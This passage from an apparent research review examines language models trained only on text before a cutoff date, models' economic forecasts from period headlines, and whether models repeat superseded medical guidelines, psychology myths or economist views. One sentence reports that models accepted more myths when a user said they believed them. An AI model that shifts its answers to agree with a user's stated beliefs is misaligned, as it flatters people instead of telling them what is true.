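Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later information in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the dates in a library catalogue. For journals and other series, the catalogue sometimes listed the year the series began rather than the year of the volume, so volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could enter the training text even if they were printed decades later.

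Another group of models, Ranke-4B, comes from the team around Göttlich and Voth. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, reports that each Ranke model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In a forum discussion of the project, iamwil's *History LLMs* (2025), Göttlich explained that the team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when several are possible.

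A series of models with different training cutoffs is useful for studying forecasts because researchers can ask the same question of models from before and after an event. Ranke-4B has versions for 1929 and 1933, on either side of the worst of the Great Depression. If the 1929 model predicted continued prosperity and the 1933 model did not, the text from those four years would be the likely cause. Göttlich and colleagues write that their models reproduce a period's beliefs and uncertainties more reliably than prompting does, but their article gives no measurements and refers readers to the project's repository for detailed results.

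### Models with recent cutoffs

Economists have trained language models only on text from before a cutoff date to avoid lookahead bias in financial research. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. To check whether later information had leaked into the training text, the researchers had each model complete sentences about presidents and major events. No model correctly completed a sentence about anything after its cutoff.

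The correct completion for one sentence about the global economy in 2020 was "Covid-19". Of the 21 models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2019, 14 wrote "Asian flu" and three wrote "Spanish flu". Most models with cutoffs from 2001 to 2009 wrongly gave George W. Bush as the president who took office in 2017, 2021 and 2025.

No expert had forecast any of this. Because the researchers always took the most probable next word, the models had to write something, and they gave a familiar example of the same kind. A vintage model's error therefore does not necessarily reflect a consensus of its period. To show that it does, a tester has to find that consensus in documents of the time and check that the model is more likely to produce it than other familiar answers.

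Some errors concerned events that the training text did cover. Models with cutoffs from 2015 to 2024 all named Bush as the president who took office in 2009, although Barack Obama had been president for years by the earliest cutoff. The models may have copied Bush's name from the line just before the gap. They are also small, and a model that misses Obama could also miss leaked information about later presidents. Its failure to predict them is therefore only modest evidence that no such information leaked into its training text.

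Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models for *DATEDGPT*, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. When asked about Claude Code, an Anthropic product released in 2025, the 2024 model invented a description. A vintage model may fail to detect that a question is about something after its cutoff, so a fluent, confident answer doesn't mean that its training text contained the claim.

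Yan and colleagues measured the value of hindsight with 61,290 news headlines about companies. Like Gao and colleagues, they used models' ratings of the headlines to predict the next day's return. When the previous year's model rated each year's headlines, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a return 0.283 percent higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330 percent. Most of the models' skill thus came from text available at the time. A study by He and colleagues reached a lower estimate, finding that at least 54 to 62 percent of the apparent predictability remained without hindsight, but it compared their models with others that were built differently and had seen far more text.

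These are forecasts in a narrow sense, since a model can recognise bad news for a company without predicting next year's inflation. Still, the results show that small models with strict cutoffs can learn something useful about the near future from period text, so their mistakes may not be entirely random.

Size is becoming less of a limitation for models with a historical cutoff. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text and saved a version at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The last version averaged 58.1 percent on seven tests of reasoning and language, compared with 69.2 percent for Gemma-3-4B, a model of the same size without a historical cutoff. Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding lookahead bias reduces performance very little. This understates the average gap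 of 11 points, though the difference is much smaller on some of the tests.

They trained their model on web text in chronological order, so each yearly version continues from the one before. For the inflation example, a tester could ask the 2020 version how fast prices would rise in 2021, then ask the 2021, 2022 and 2023 versions how fast they had risen. If later versions still repeated the old forecast, the tester could see how many years of corrections it took to displace it. The studies of these three series focus on stock returns, general ability and leakage, and don't report such a test.

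### Objections from historians

Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) object in *The Archive is Not a Toy* that talkie's corpus consists mostly of published work by white, male and elite authors, that the team chose text that was easy to obtain, and that the chatbot presents the result as the voice of 1930. Much of the past never reached print, and much of what did has never been digitised. Farr had raised gaps in the archive with two of the developers five months before the release.

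The builders of these models accept much of this. Göttlich and colleagues report that Ahmad, a participant in their workshop, warned that archives survive and are digitised unequally, and that this shapes every such model. The Ranke-4B project states that published text overrepresents educated people and dominant viewpoints. Luo and colleagues say their corpus centres on the United States and Britain.

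The objection rules out using talkie to find out what ordinary people believed in 1930. It matters less for identifying a period consensus, because experts and the press did publish, but the corpus would still need the right experts and newspapers in sensible proportions. TypewriterLM's corpus doesn't meet this requirement, since books from Harvard's library make up 97.7 percent of it and its listed sources include no newspapers.

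Polay and colleagues also write that the developers claim predictive abilities for talkie without giving other researchers a way to reproduce the experiment. Levine and colleagues are more cautious than this suggests. They call the surprise measurement an early attempt and say they are still developing tests of forecasting. Anyone can download the model, and Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in surprise with a different list of events, though neither they nor Levine and colleagues measured a forecast.

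The complaint that talkie's training data is unreleased is harder to answer. If talkie confidently predicts peace, an outside researcher can't count how many of its training documents predicted peace too, or look for documents from after the cutoff that might have influenced the reply. Luo and colleagues released their data along with their model, so both checks are possible, but their corpus has no newspapers and is therefore poor evidence of what the press expected.

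## Does a model given only period news reproduce that period's errors?

Giving a modern model the news from an earlier month and asking it what will happen next costs less than training a vintage model. If its predictions are wrong in the same way as people's expectations were at the time, period news may be enough to reproduce a period's mistakes.

Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, tried this with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT and now many generations old. Bybee sampled 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month between 1984 and 2021 and gave the model one headline at a time, with no date. For each headline, Bybee asked whether the news would increase or decrease a named quantity, such as the S&P 500 share index or US consumer prices. The model had to answer "increase", "decrease" or "uncertain" and add a confidence, a magnitude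 and a short explanation.

A 1989 headline reported that American companies had won wider access to Japan's mobile phone market. GPT-3.5 predicted that this would raise the S&P 500, lower unemployment and, by increasing competition, lower consumer prices. Bybee collected roughly 130,000 such answers for each of 14 quantities.

### From headlines to a monthly figure

Bybee combined the answers into a *balance statistic*, a measure that many opinion surveys also use:

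balance = (increases − decreases) / (increases + decreases)

Suppose the model outputs "increase" for 45 of a month's 300 headlines, "decrease" for 80 and "uncertain" for 175, which is close to the average split for the S&P 500. The balance is (45 − 80) / (45 + 80) = −0.28. It can range from −1, when every definite answer is "decrease", to 1, when every one is "increase".

The balance excludes uncertain answers, which makes some monthly figures very noisy. For consumer prices, GPT-3.5 answered "uncertain" 86 percent of the time, leaving about 43 usable headlines in a typical month. With 24 answers of "increase" and 19 of "decrease", the balance is 0.12, but its standard error is about 0.15 even if the headlines are independent. Pooling three months, as Bybee did for most comparisons, reduces the standard error to about 0.09.

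The balance also has no units. A value of 0.12 means that slightly more headlines pointed to higher prices than to lower ones, but it doesn't correspond to a particular inflation rate.

### Optimism after prices have risen

Bybee compared the balance for the S&P 500 with two surveys of expected stock returns. Its correlation was 0.35 with the survey of individual investors and 0.59 with the survey of companies' chief financial officers, an average of 0.47. Earlier research had found an average correlation of 0.43 among surveys of this kind, so GPT-3.5's answers matched the surveys about as well as such surveys match each other.

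The answers also shared investors' well-known tendency to expect high returns after prices have risen, which economists call *extrapolation*. The correlation between GPT-3.5's expectations and the previous year's stock returns was 0.32, compared with 0.17 for the individual investors. Over the shorter period that the finance chiefs' survey covers, the correlations were 0.12 for the model and 0.08 for the survey, and neither was statistically significant.

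Returns tended to be lower after periods when the model's expectations were more optimistic, and the same was true of the surveys. This is the study's best evidence that a model given period news can reproduce the errors people made at the time.

*The Ghost in the Machine* (Bybee, 2023), a later version of the study, extended the generated expectations to 120 years and built a measure of their systematic errors. According to *Bybee 2025 Discussion* (Chaudhry, 2025), this measure helped predict which industries' share prices would crash. It might therefore help find periods of shared over-optimism for a test of refuted forecasts.

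### Forecasts that move too slowly

For economic variables such as inflation and output, Bybee used the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Its average forecasts are known for *under-reaction*, which means that they move in the right direction after news but not far enough. Economists detect this by comparing forecast errors with forecast revisions:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

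Suppose forecasters raise their inflation forecast from 2 to 3 percent and inflation turns out to be 4 percent. The revision and the remaining error are both 1 percentage point. If this happens regularly, b is positive, because upward revisions tend to come before outcomes above the revised forecast. A negative b indicates *over-reaction*, where forecasters revise too far.

A larger b means the forecasters adjust more slowly. If each revision closes a share G of the gap between the old forecast and the outcome, then b = (1 − G)/G. Closing half the gap gives b = 1, and closing four-fifths gives b = 0.25.

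Bybee concludes that GPT-3.5's expectations show the same under-reaction, but the test doesn't quite establish this. Bybee couldn't calculate the model's own forecast errors, because the balance has no units, and instead tested whether the balance predicted the *professionals'* errors. Across the economic variables, the balance had a correlation of 0.14 with those errors, compared with 0.12 for the professionals' own revisions, and only the model's correlation was statistically significant. For consumer prices, the model's correlation was 0.32, meaning that inflation tended to exceed the professionals' forecasts when headlines pushed GPT-3.5 towards "increase".

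This correlation would arise if the professionals responded too slowly to news that GPT-3.5 picked up from the headlines. A model that responded fully to the news, or one that had memorized the outcome, could produce the same correlation. The result is good evidence that professional forecasters under-react to news, but not that the model does.

The balance also followed changes in the professionals' forecasts rather than their level. Across all the variables, its correlation was 0.26 with their revisions and 0.07 with the forecasts themselves, which is not distinguishable from zero. For consumer prices, the correlations were 0.34 and −0.12. In early 2021, such a measure might have shown that experts were becoming slightly more worried about inflation, but not that they expected it to be about 2 percent.

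### Checks for memory

GPT-3.5's training text overlapped with almost all of the articles, so Bybee made two checks for memorisation. The first used articles from September 2021 to March 2023, after the model's training period. The correlation was 0.46 with the weekly investor survey and 0.61 with professionals' revisions, so the match with surveys doesn't depend on the model having seen them. But the 0.61 figure comes from 13 variables over only five quarters, all during one surge in inflation and interest rates, so it is closer to a single test than to 65 separate ones.

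The other check compared how closely GPT-3.5's expectations tracked the professionals' revisions and the actual outcomes. The expectations followed the revisions (a coefficient of 0.25) and had almost no additional relationship with the outcomes (0.02). This is good evidence that the model wasn't simply recalling what happened. It could still have been recalling what experts predicted, which would also produce a close match with the revisions. The articles from after the training period are more useful for testing that possibility.

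### Is the error in the model or in the news?

Bybee describes each expectation as F = g(θ), where θ is the month's news and g is the model's fixed way of responding to it. The bias could come from either, and Bybee's results don't show which. Newspapers might print more cheerful headlines after share prices rise, making even a sensible reader too optimistic. Or the model might respond to a report of rising prices by predicting another rise. It processed each headline separately, so its input never included a run of good months.

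Chaudhry suggests two experiments. One is to give the model irrelevant headlines, such as celebrity gossip, and remove the "uncertain" option. If it still predicts a rise in the S&P 500 for 60 percent of them, that rate is its starting assumption. The other is to invent headlines in which share prices rise but companies' cash flows fall, or the reverse, to see which kind of news drives its expectations. Researchers could also remove all articles on one subject and check whether the errors shrink.

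Experiments without news show that at least some of the bias is in the model. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, the past 12 monthly returns of large US companies, without names or dates, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. Its forecasts rose with past returns, most strongly with the latest month's. The prompt had no headlines to make the model optimistic and no obvious clues to help it recall the outcome.

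Gao and colleagues also applied the regression of errors on revisions to Qwen3-32B's own forecasts of artificial number series. The coefficient b was negative, between −0.46 and −0.26 depending on the series. At −0.46, when the model raised its forecast by 1 point, the outcome tended to fall short of the new forecast by almost half a point. This is over-reaction, the opposite of the error that economists find in average professional forecasts. Number series are a different task from headlines, but the result is another reason to doubt that GPT-3.5's supposed under-reaction came from the model itself.

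The researchers suggest that the bias comes from financial journalism and analysts' reports in the training text, which often assume that trends will continue. This is plausible, but they didn't compare models trained with and without such text. They removed most of the bias with further training on better forecasts.

### Biases that shrink in larger models

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models, none newer than the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 generations. Each model answered ten questions on which people typically form mistaken beliefs, for example by ignoring sample size. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro for two.

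They also gave six of the models a chart of 40 past values and asked them to predict later ones. The values followed the rule

next value = ρ × current value + a random shock

where ρ, the persistence, is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5 and the current value is 40, the best forecast is 20 for the next step and 1.25 for five steps ahead. A forecaster who believes that ρ is 0.8 would predict 32 and 13.1. Overestimating persistence is a form of extrapolation, because it makes a temporary high look lasting.

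The three smaller models overestimated persistence, as people do. The larger models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were close to correct for the next value but overestimated persistence when forecasting five steps ahead. Since many refuted forecasts looked a year or more ahead, accurate answers about the next month or quarter would be weak evidence that a model avoids the errors in those forecasts.

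Telling the models to think as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to the belief questions by only about 3 percentage points, but telling the larger models the form of the rule behind the numbers, and that ρ was between 0 and 1, made their next-step forecasts more biased. All of these models are now old, and Bini and colleagues did not test whether newer ones still have the remaining bias.

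### The same experiment with a look inside the model

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) repeated Bybee's experiment with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, and *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021. They consider their results broadly in line with Bybee's for 13 of the 14 variables. The table shows how closely each model's expectations followed revisions in the professional survey.

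| Variable | GPT-3.5, 1984–2021 | Gemma-2-9B, 2000–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Business investment | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| GDP growth | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Consumer prices | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| GDP price index | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Yield on top-rated corporate bonds | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 0.34 | −0.20 |

The relationship disappeared for corporate bonds, so "broadly in line" overstates the agreement there. But a different model reproduced much of the pattern, so it wasn't peculiar to GPT-3.5.

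The researchers count only the Treasury bill result as a failure, and it came mainly from the 2008 financial crisis. Gemma predicted that the rate would rise, while professional forecasters expected it to fall. When asked about a housing crisis, Gemma answered that nervous investors would buy Treasury bills and push up the rate. This is backwards, because higher demand raises a bill's price and lowers its yield. The answer also left out the central bank, which cuts interest rates in a crisis.

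The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They matched 7,278 of these features to 46 economic topics, such as inflation and monetary policy. They could then strengthen one feature and see how the model's answer changed.

Strengthening the feature most closely associated with quantitative easing (large-scale bond purchases by a central bank) made Gemma predict that the rate would fall instead, citing the central bank's response. The news and the prompt were the same, so in this case the error came from how the model processed the news. Forecasters in 2008 had the direction right, so it was not an error of the period either. A wrong forecast from old news can therefore be entirely the model's own, and only a comparison with what people expected at the time can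 reveal this. However, Chen and colleagues chose the feature after seeing the mistake, so the experiment doesn't show that the method could find such errors in advance.

They also asked Gemma how important each topic was to its predictions, and its answers only partly agreed with each topic's measured contribution. For four variables, including the Treasury bill rate, the agreement was not statistically significant. The short explanations that Bybee collected may therefore be unreliable evidence of why GPT-3.5 made the same errors as investors.

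### Economists with different memories

Stevanović used economic data instead of news to test whether a model's forecasts depend on the professional experience it is told to assume. He asked Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o to forecast US inflation for 2021 using the data available in January, April, July and October of that year. Some prompts described an economist who had worked through the oil shocks and high inflation of the 1970s. Others described one whose career began in the mid-2000s, and a neutral version gave no biography. He ran each combination five times, which produced 120 forecasts.

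| Data from | Experienced economist | Young economist | Gap | Months left to forecast | Gap over those months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 | 12 | 1.45 |
| April 2021 | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 | 9 | 2.27 |
| October 2021 | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 | 3 | 1.52 |

The first three columns of figures are Stevanović's averages for the whole year, and the last column is calculated from them. In January, the "young" forecast was close to the consensus of the time, and the models' stated reasoning for it resembled the explanation economists gave then. The young economist's answers described supply disruptions as temporary and rapid money supply growth as noise, while the experienced economist's answers described both as signs of lasting inflation.

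Both models' training text almost certainly contained the true figure of nearly 7 percent. Stevanović's argument for using them anyway rests on what he calls *common training leakage*. Suppose that knowledge of the outcome adds an amount λ to each forecast:

gap = (experienced + λ₁) − (young + λ₂)

If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, they cancel out, and the difference between the forecasts reflects only the assigned experience, even if the individual forecasts are badly contaminated.

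The assumption could easily fail. The experienced economist's biography mentions the 1970s oil embargo and stagflation, and many articles written after 2021 compare that period with the recent surge. This biography might therefore prompt the model to recall more about the outcome than the other biography does. Stevanović replies that the neutral forecasts always fell between the other two, and that the gap narrowed during the year, which a fixed memory of the outcome would not easily explain.

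The gap narrowed mainly because less of the year was left to forecast, so the narrowing is weaker evidence than it looks. By October, both averages already included nine months of actual data, and the forecasts could differ only for the last three months. For those months they were still about 1.5 points apart, much as in January.

The models' forecasts for those three months were poor, which is a better reason to doubt that they were simply recalling the outcome. Inflation averaged about 10 percent at an annual rate, while the experienced version predicted 5.5 percent and the young one 4 percent. But this doesn't show that any leakage of later information was the same for both versions.

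Chen and colleagues found another problem with assigning roles. When they told Gemma to be more risk-averse, its internal representations of unrelated topics changed too, the largest by about half as much as that of risk aversion. In one test, Gemma had to choose between two projects of equal risk, and as the instruction became stronger, it eventually chose the one worth $7 million over the one worth $12 million. A biography changes much more of the prompt than an instruction about risk, so the gap between Stevanović's two economists may not be due to their experience alone.

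### From a forecast to a statement of fact

These studies gave models old headlines or data and requested forecasts. None asked what happened afterwards, so they didn't test whether a model presents a refuted consensus as fact. For example, a model that answers "decrease" to a 1989 headline makes no claim about what prices later did.

GPT-4o recalled past US inflation almost exactly in Lopez-Lira and colleagues' tests, so it would probably have given the right figure for 2021 if Stevanović had asked for it. Its low forecast when prompted to answer as a young economist is therefore better evidence that it can imitate the old consensus than that it would state that consensus as fact.

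The studies also lack matched control forecasts. Bybee's correlations cover good and bad years together, so a model that followed expert opinion equally closely in both would match the surveys well. A more direct test would give a model news from periods when the consensus failed and from matched periods when it succeeded, and then, in separate conversations without the news, ask it what happened. If the forecasts followed the consensus in both kinds of period but the factual answers were correct, the model would have reproduced the consensus's errors only when given the period's news.

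## Do current models still state explanations and advice that have been overturned?

Studies of medical advice address this question more directly than the news experiments, because researchers ask a model what is true instead of what will happen. Changes in medical advice are also well documented, since professional societies publish dated clinical guidelines and revise them periodically. Researchers can therefore check whether a model gives the old recommendation or the new one.

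The best models tested usually give current advice but still give the old advice on a noticeable minority of questions. However, most of the changes in advice that these tests cover are refinements, and only some resemble a refuted consensus.

The tests also lag behind the models people use. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model a medical study names and the study's publication. That gap grew from 4.0 to 18.2 months between January 2023 and June 2026. The newest model tested in the studies below is GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.

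### Reviews that changed their verdict

Cochrane publishes reviews that combine the available research on a medical question, and updates many of them as new trials appear. For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected the abstracts of these reviews from 2000 to January 2024. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each abstract into a question and label the conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and its verdict had changed on 512 of them. Two annotators, one a physician, checked all 512 by hand.

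The researchers asked eight models these questions without giving them anything to read. The share of answers that matched the outdated verdict ranged from 32.0 percent for OLMo 2 to 40.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Six of the models gave answers that fitted the outdated verdicts slightly better than the latest ones.

These figures are less alarming than they look. A model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would match the outdated one a third of the time, and with 512 questions luck alone could raise that to about 37.4 percent. Only GPT-4o, Mistral 24B and DeepSeek-V3 exceeded this. A model's general caution also affects the result, as four simple strategies show:

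| Strategy | Matches the outdated verdict | Matches the latest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 33% | 33% |
| Always "supported" | 30% | 43% |
| Always "refuted" | 24% | 26% |
| Always "not enough information" | 46% | 31% |

A model that always answered "not enough information" would look more outdated than any of the eight models, even if it had never learned anything from a Cochrane review.

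The most common change in *Facts Fade Fast*, in 237 of the 512 cases, was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict. The earlier verdict may have been correct at the time, so later evidence didn't refute it. For example, Cochrane found too little evidence in 2006 to judge whether people with sickle cell disease in malarial areas should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria. By 2019 it supported the practice. Llama 3.3 answered that research did not recommend it. *Facts Fade Fast* presents this as outdated knowledge, but the answer matches neither verdict.

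A question about probiotics for premature babies is a better example. In 2014, a Cochrane review concluded that probiotics prevent severe necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, and strongly supported a change in practice. The 2023 review found the evidence too weak to guide practice and called for more large trials. Mistral 24B still asserted the old conclusion, answering that probiotics can reduce the risk and citing the 2014 review as support. Even here, the later review weakened the claim but did not show it to be false.

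Vladika and colleagues also read many of the models' explanations and found that wrong answers often relied on reviews and other studies that were many years old. This is good evidence that memory of old research causes some of the errors, but we can't tell from the percentages how many.

### Old and new guidelines

A multiple-choice test can separate outdated answers from other mistakes more clearly. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), each of 721 questions offered the current guideline's recommendation, the one it replaced, two plausible recommendations that matched neither guideline, and "I don't know". The researchers used language models to find differences between successive guidelines and write the questions.

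| Model | Current advice | Superseded advice | Either of the other two wrong options | "I don't know" or no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 chose the superseded advice about five times as often as the other two wrong options combined. This is much stronger evidence than the Cochrane figures that models learned old advice, although a real former recommendation may just be a more convincing wrong answer than an invented one. GPT-4o looks better than GPT-5 mainly because it often declined to choose. Among definite answers, GPT-4o chose the superseded advice 14 percent of the time and GPT-5 17 percent.

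Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the old recommendation the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25 and 54 percent of what the same models had scored on current guidance. GPT-5 scored 38 percent on the historical questions and 80 percent on the current ones. (The 80 percent is higher than the figure in the table, apparently because it leaves out unusable answers and "I don't know".)

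A model can be bad at recalling old guidance and still give it when asked about current practice. Suppose a model gives only one recommendation on each of 100 subjects, whatever year the question specifies. If it gives the current advice on 80 subjects, the old advice on 17 and something else on three, it will score 80 percent on current questions and 17 percent on historical ones. It will also give superseded advice on those 17 subjects when asked about current practice.

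Low historical accuracy is therefore poor evidence that models repeat old advice. A model that gave today's advice whatever year it was asked about would score zero on the historical questions, yet it would never repeat a superseded recommendation. It would fail to match advice to the right year, so it couldn't tell a historian what doctors recommended in 2010.

Guan and colleagues suggest that models may lose older guidance during training. Or they may retain it but make too little use of the date, like Duderstadt and Helm's model, which named Obama as president regardless of the year. GPT-5 did use the date to some extent, since its historical score was 38 percent and ignoring the date would have given about 17 percent.

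Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring how often models stick to old advice regardless of the year. Each model had to say whether it agreed with the old and new statements according to the latest guideline in each year from 2000 to 2026. The share of items for which a model accepted the old statement and rejected the new one in every year was 0 percent for GPT-5, 5.5 percent for GPT-4.1, 7.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 12.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

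GPT-5's answers followed no coherent pattern for 78 percent of the items, but this figure may overstate the model's inconsistency. Each item required 54 answers, so if a single slip were enough to break a pattern, a model that slipped at random on 1 percent of answers would fail on 42 percent of items. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, accepted both statements in every year for 53 percent of the items, which looks more like a tendency to agree than a belief in old medicine.

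### When the model can read the revision

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,709 guideline revisions, drawn from guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had collected. In the main test, a model received the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and had to write the new recommendation. This measures whether the model keeps the old advice despite the newer evidence in the prompt, rather than what it remembers.

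GPT-5 graded each answer on several criteria. An answer counted as recognising the revision if it reflected the direction of the change, and as clinically correct if it was consistent with the new guideline. It counted as fully incorporating the revision only if it also included every clinically important detail, such as the dose, the patient group and the strength of the recommendation.

| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
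|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

An answer can fail this test by leaving out a detail of the new advice, without repeating any of the old. So although even GPT-5.6 Sol fails in about a fifth of cases (last column), it may repeat old advice less often than that. Qwen3-4B, the model the researchers studied most closely, failed to incorporate the revision fully in 41.5 percent of its answers but kept superseded advice in only 5.9 percent.

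Omissions can still be serious. Two doctors reviewed 300 answers and found that 144 did not fully incorporate the revision, including 61 that were clinically wrong.

The two kinds of failure also responded differently to a prompt change. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence, the share of answers with superseded advice fell from 5.9 to 4.3 percent. The share that fully incorporated the evidence barely changed, from 58.5 to 59.3 percent, which is within the margin of error.

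Qwen3-4B was more likely to incorporate a revision fully when the old and new recommendations used similar words, and less likely when the new one was long. Neither feature predicted whether old advice would remain in its answers, but the type of revision did. Old advice remained in 10.7 percent of answers when the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, 10.6 percent when it had extended the recommendation to more patients, and 3.0 percent when the recommendation was entirely new.

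The low figure for new recommendations isn't surprising, since there was little old advice for models to repeat. The researchers used this group as their baseline, which makes models look especially likely to repeat old advice for the other types of recommendation. Comparing two types that both changed existing advice would be more informative.

### Coverage, age and type of change

The two studies that tested models' memory both found that models do worse on recent medicine. In Vladika and colleagues' full set of 16,501 questions, the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any year before 2016. Guan and colleagues found a gradual decline for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the knowledge cutoff.

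A plausible reason is that training data contains more text about older findings. Vladika and colleagues searched for the title of each review in Dolma, the public corpus used to train OLMo, and found that older reviews appeared more often. Text about recent findings may not have had time to accumulate, as Crane and colleagues suggested for economic data.

But the volume of text can't be the whole explanation. The old advice had usually been in print for several years longer, yet GPT-5 chose the current advice nearly five times as often. The share of documents supporting each side might explain this better, since Jia and colleagues found it more informative than the raw count, but neither medical study measured it. The studies also didn't test whether widely discussed changes produce fewer outdated answers than obscure changes of the same age, so they can't separate the effect of coverage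 from that of age.

"Age" can also mean the number of years between the old guideline and the new one. Zeng and colleagues found no significant relationship between this gap and whether models kept the old advice. This is consistent with the other studies, because a model given the new guideline in its prompt doesn't need to have seen it often in training.

When a model repeats old advice even after reading the correction, the best-supported explanation is the type of change, though the evidence comes from one small model. When a model answers from memory, coverage in the training data is more likely to matter, but nobody has shown this directly. A better test would be to ask models the questions without any documents and record the date, the type of change and the share of supporting text for each question.

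The type of change also affects how much guideline studies can show about refuted consensus. Of Zeng and colleagues' 1,709 revisions, 541 were additions, while only 148 (9 percent) replaced earlier advice (73) or removed it (75). Even a replacement may mean that doctors found a better drug, not that the old one never worked.

### Explanations that went out of fashion

Medical reversals, in which a trial shows that a standard practice did not work, resemble failed forecasts more than most guideline changes do. But testing a model on them reveals more about its advice than about its explanations. A model could correctly recommend antibiotics for an ulcer caused by *Helicobacter pylori* and still name stress as the main cause of ulcers in general. A question about treatment would not reveal that error.

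Medicine may also be an unusually easy case for models. When a medical society withdraws a recommendation, it publishes a new guideline that doctors cite. A fashionable explanation for a social or economic trend, like an obscure forecast, may fade without any such correction. If so, the medical results would understate how often models repeat such explanations.

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 popular myths were true, including the claim that stress is the primary cause of ulcers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8 percent of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22 percent, and GPT-4o accepted 24 percent. Two sets of human answers from an earlier study had acceptance rates of 51 and 63 percent. The models accepted more of the myths when the user said they believed them.

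This is encouraging, but all 50 claims counted as false, so a model that answered "false" every time would have scored perfectly. The test needs similar true claims as controls. Also, most of the myths were popular beliefs that were never the expert consensus; for example, few psychologists ever thought people use only 10 percent of their brains.

Some older TruthfulQA questions concern findings that influenced psychologists before other researchers disputed them. One is what law Roy Baumeister's experiments on "ego depletion" established. In *Truth Forest* (2023), Llama 2-Chat's answer was that self-control is a limited resource that people can use up. Its answer to another question was that Amy Cuddy's experiments on "power poses" had established a fundamental principle of nonverbal communication. Both answers present contested explanations as fact, but the model is several generations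 old and the wording of the questions assumed that a law or principle existed.

A study of autism appears to contradict the psychology results. In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) gave 28 true and false statements to 178 people in Spain and to May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. They report an error rate of 44.8 percent for the models and 36.2 percent for the people.

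The published human error rate doesn't match the study's results for individual statements. On average, 22 percent of participants agreed with a given myth and 28 percent failed to agree with a given fact, for an error rate of about 24 percent. Average agreement across all statements, true and false, is about 37 percent, which is much closer to the published figure. If the published "error rate" measures agreement, the models may have scored higher partly because they agreed with more true statements. The result is therefore weak evidence that models agree with more myths than people do.

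We found no comparable test for nutrition advice or past forecasts about AI, though one may exist. The method would suit both subjects because official dietary guidelines are dated and predictions about AI often include a year.

### Agreeing with economists

The Clark Center's panels of leading economists in the United States and Europe have voted on economic propositions since 2011. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 885 of these propositions to 15 models and compared each answer with the panel's most common vote. The five possible answers ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

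The 15 models' rates of matching the economists' most common vote ranged from 45.2 percent (Grok 4.1) to 64.6 percent (Gemini 3.0 Flash). Individual economists matched it 52.4 percent of the time, and 13 of the models did so more often. The models almost never answered "strongly agree," which economists chose in 13.1 percent of cases. They could have matched the most common vote even more often if they had used that answer.

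The models' answers matched the economists' views less closely on propositions from recent years. Most of this decline disappeared when Gürdal and Torul adjusted for how divided and uncertain the economists were, which suggests that the models differ from economists mainly where there is no clear consensus. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers also moved further from the economists' views just after its knowledge cutoff, which would be expected if it had partly learned those views from its training text. Claude 3 Haiku showed no such change.

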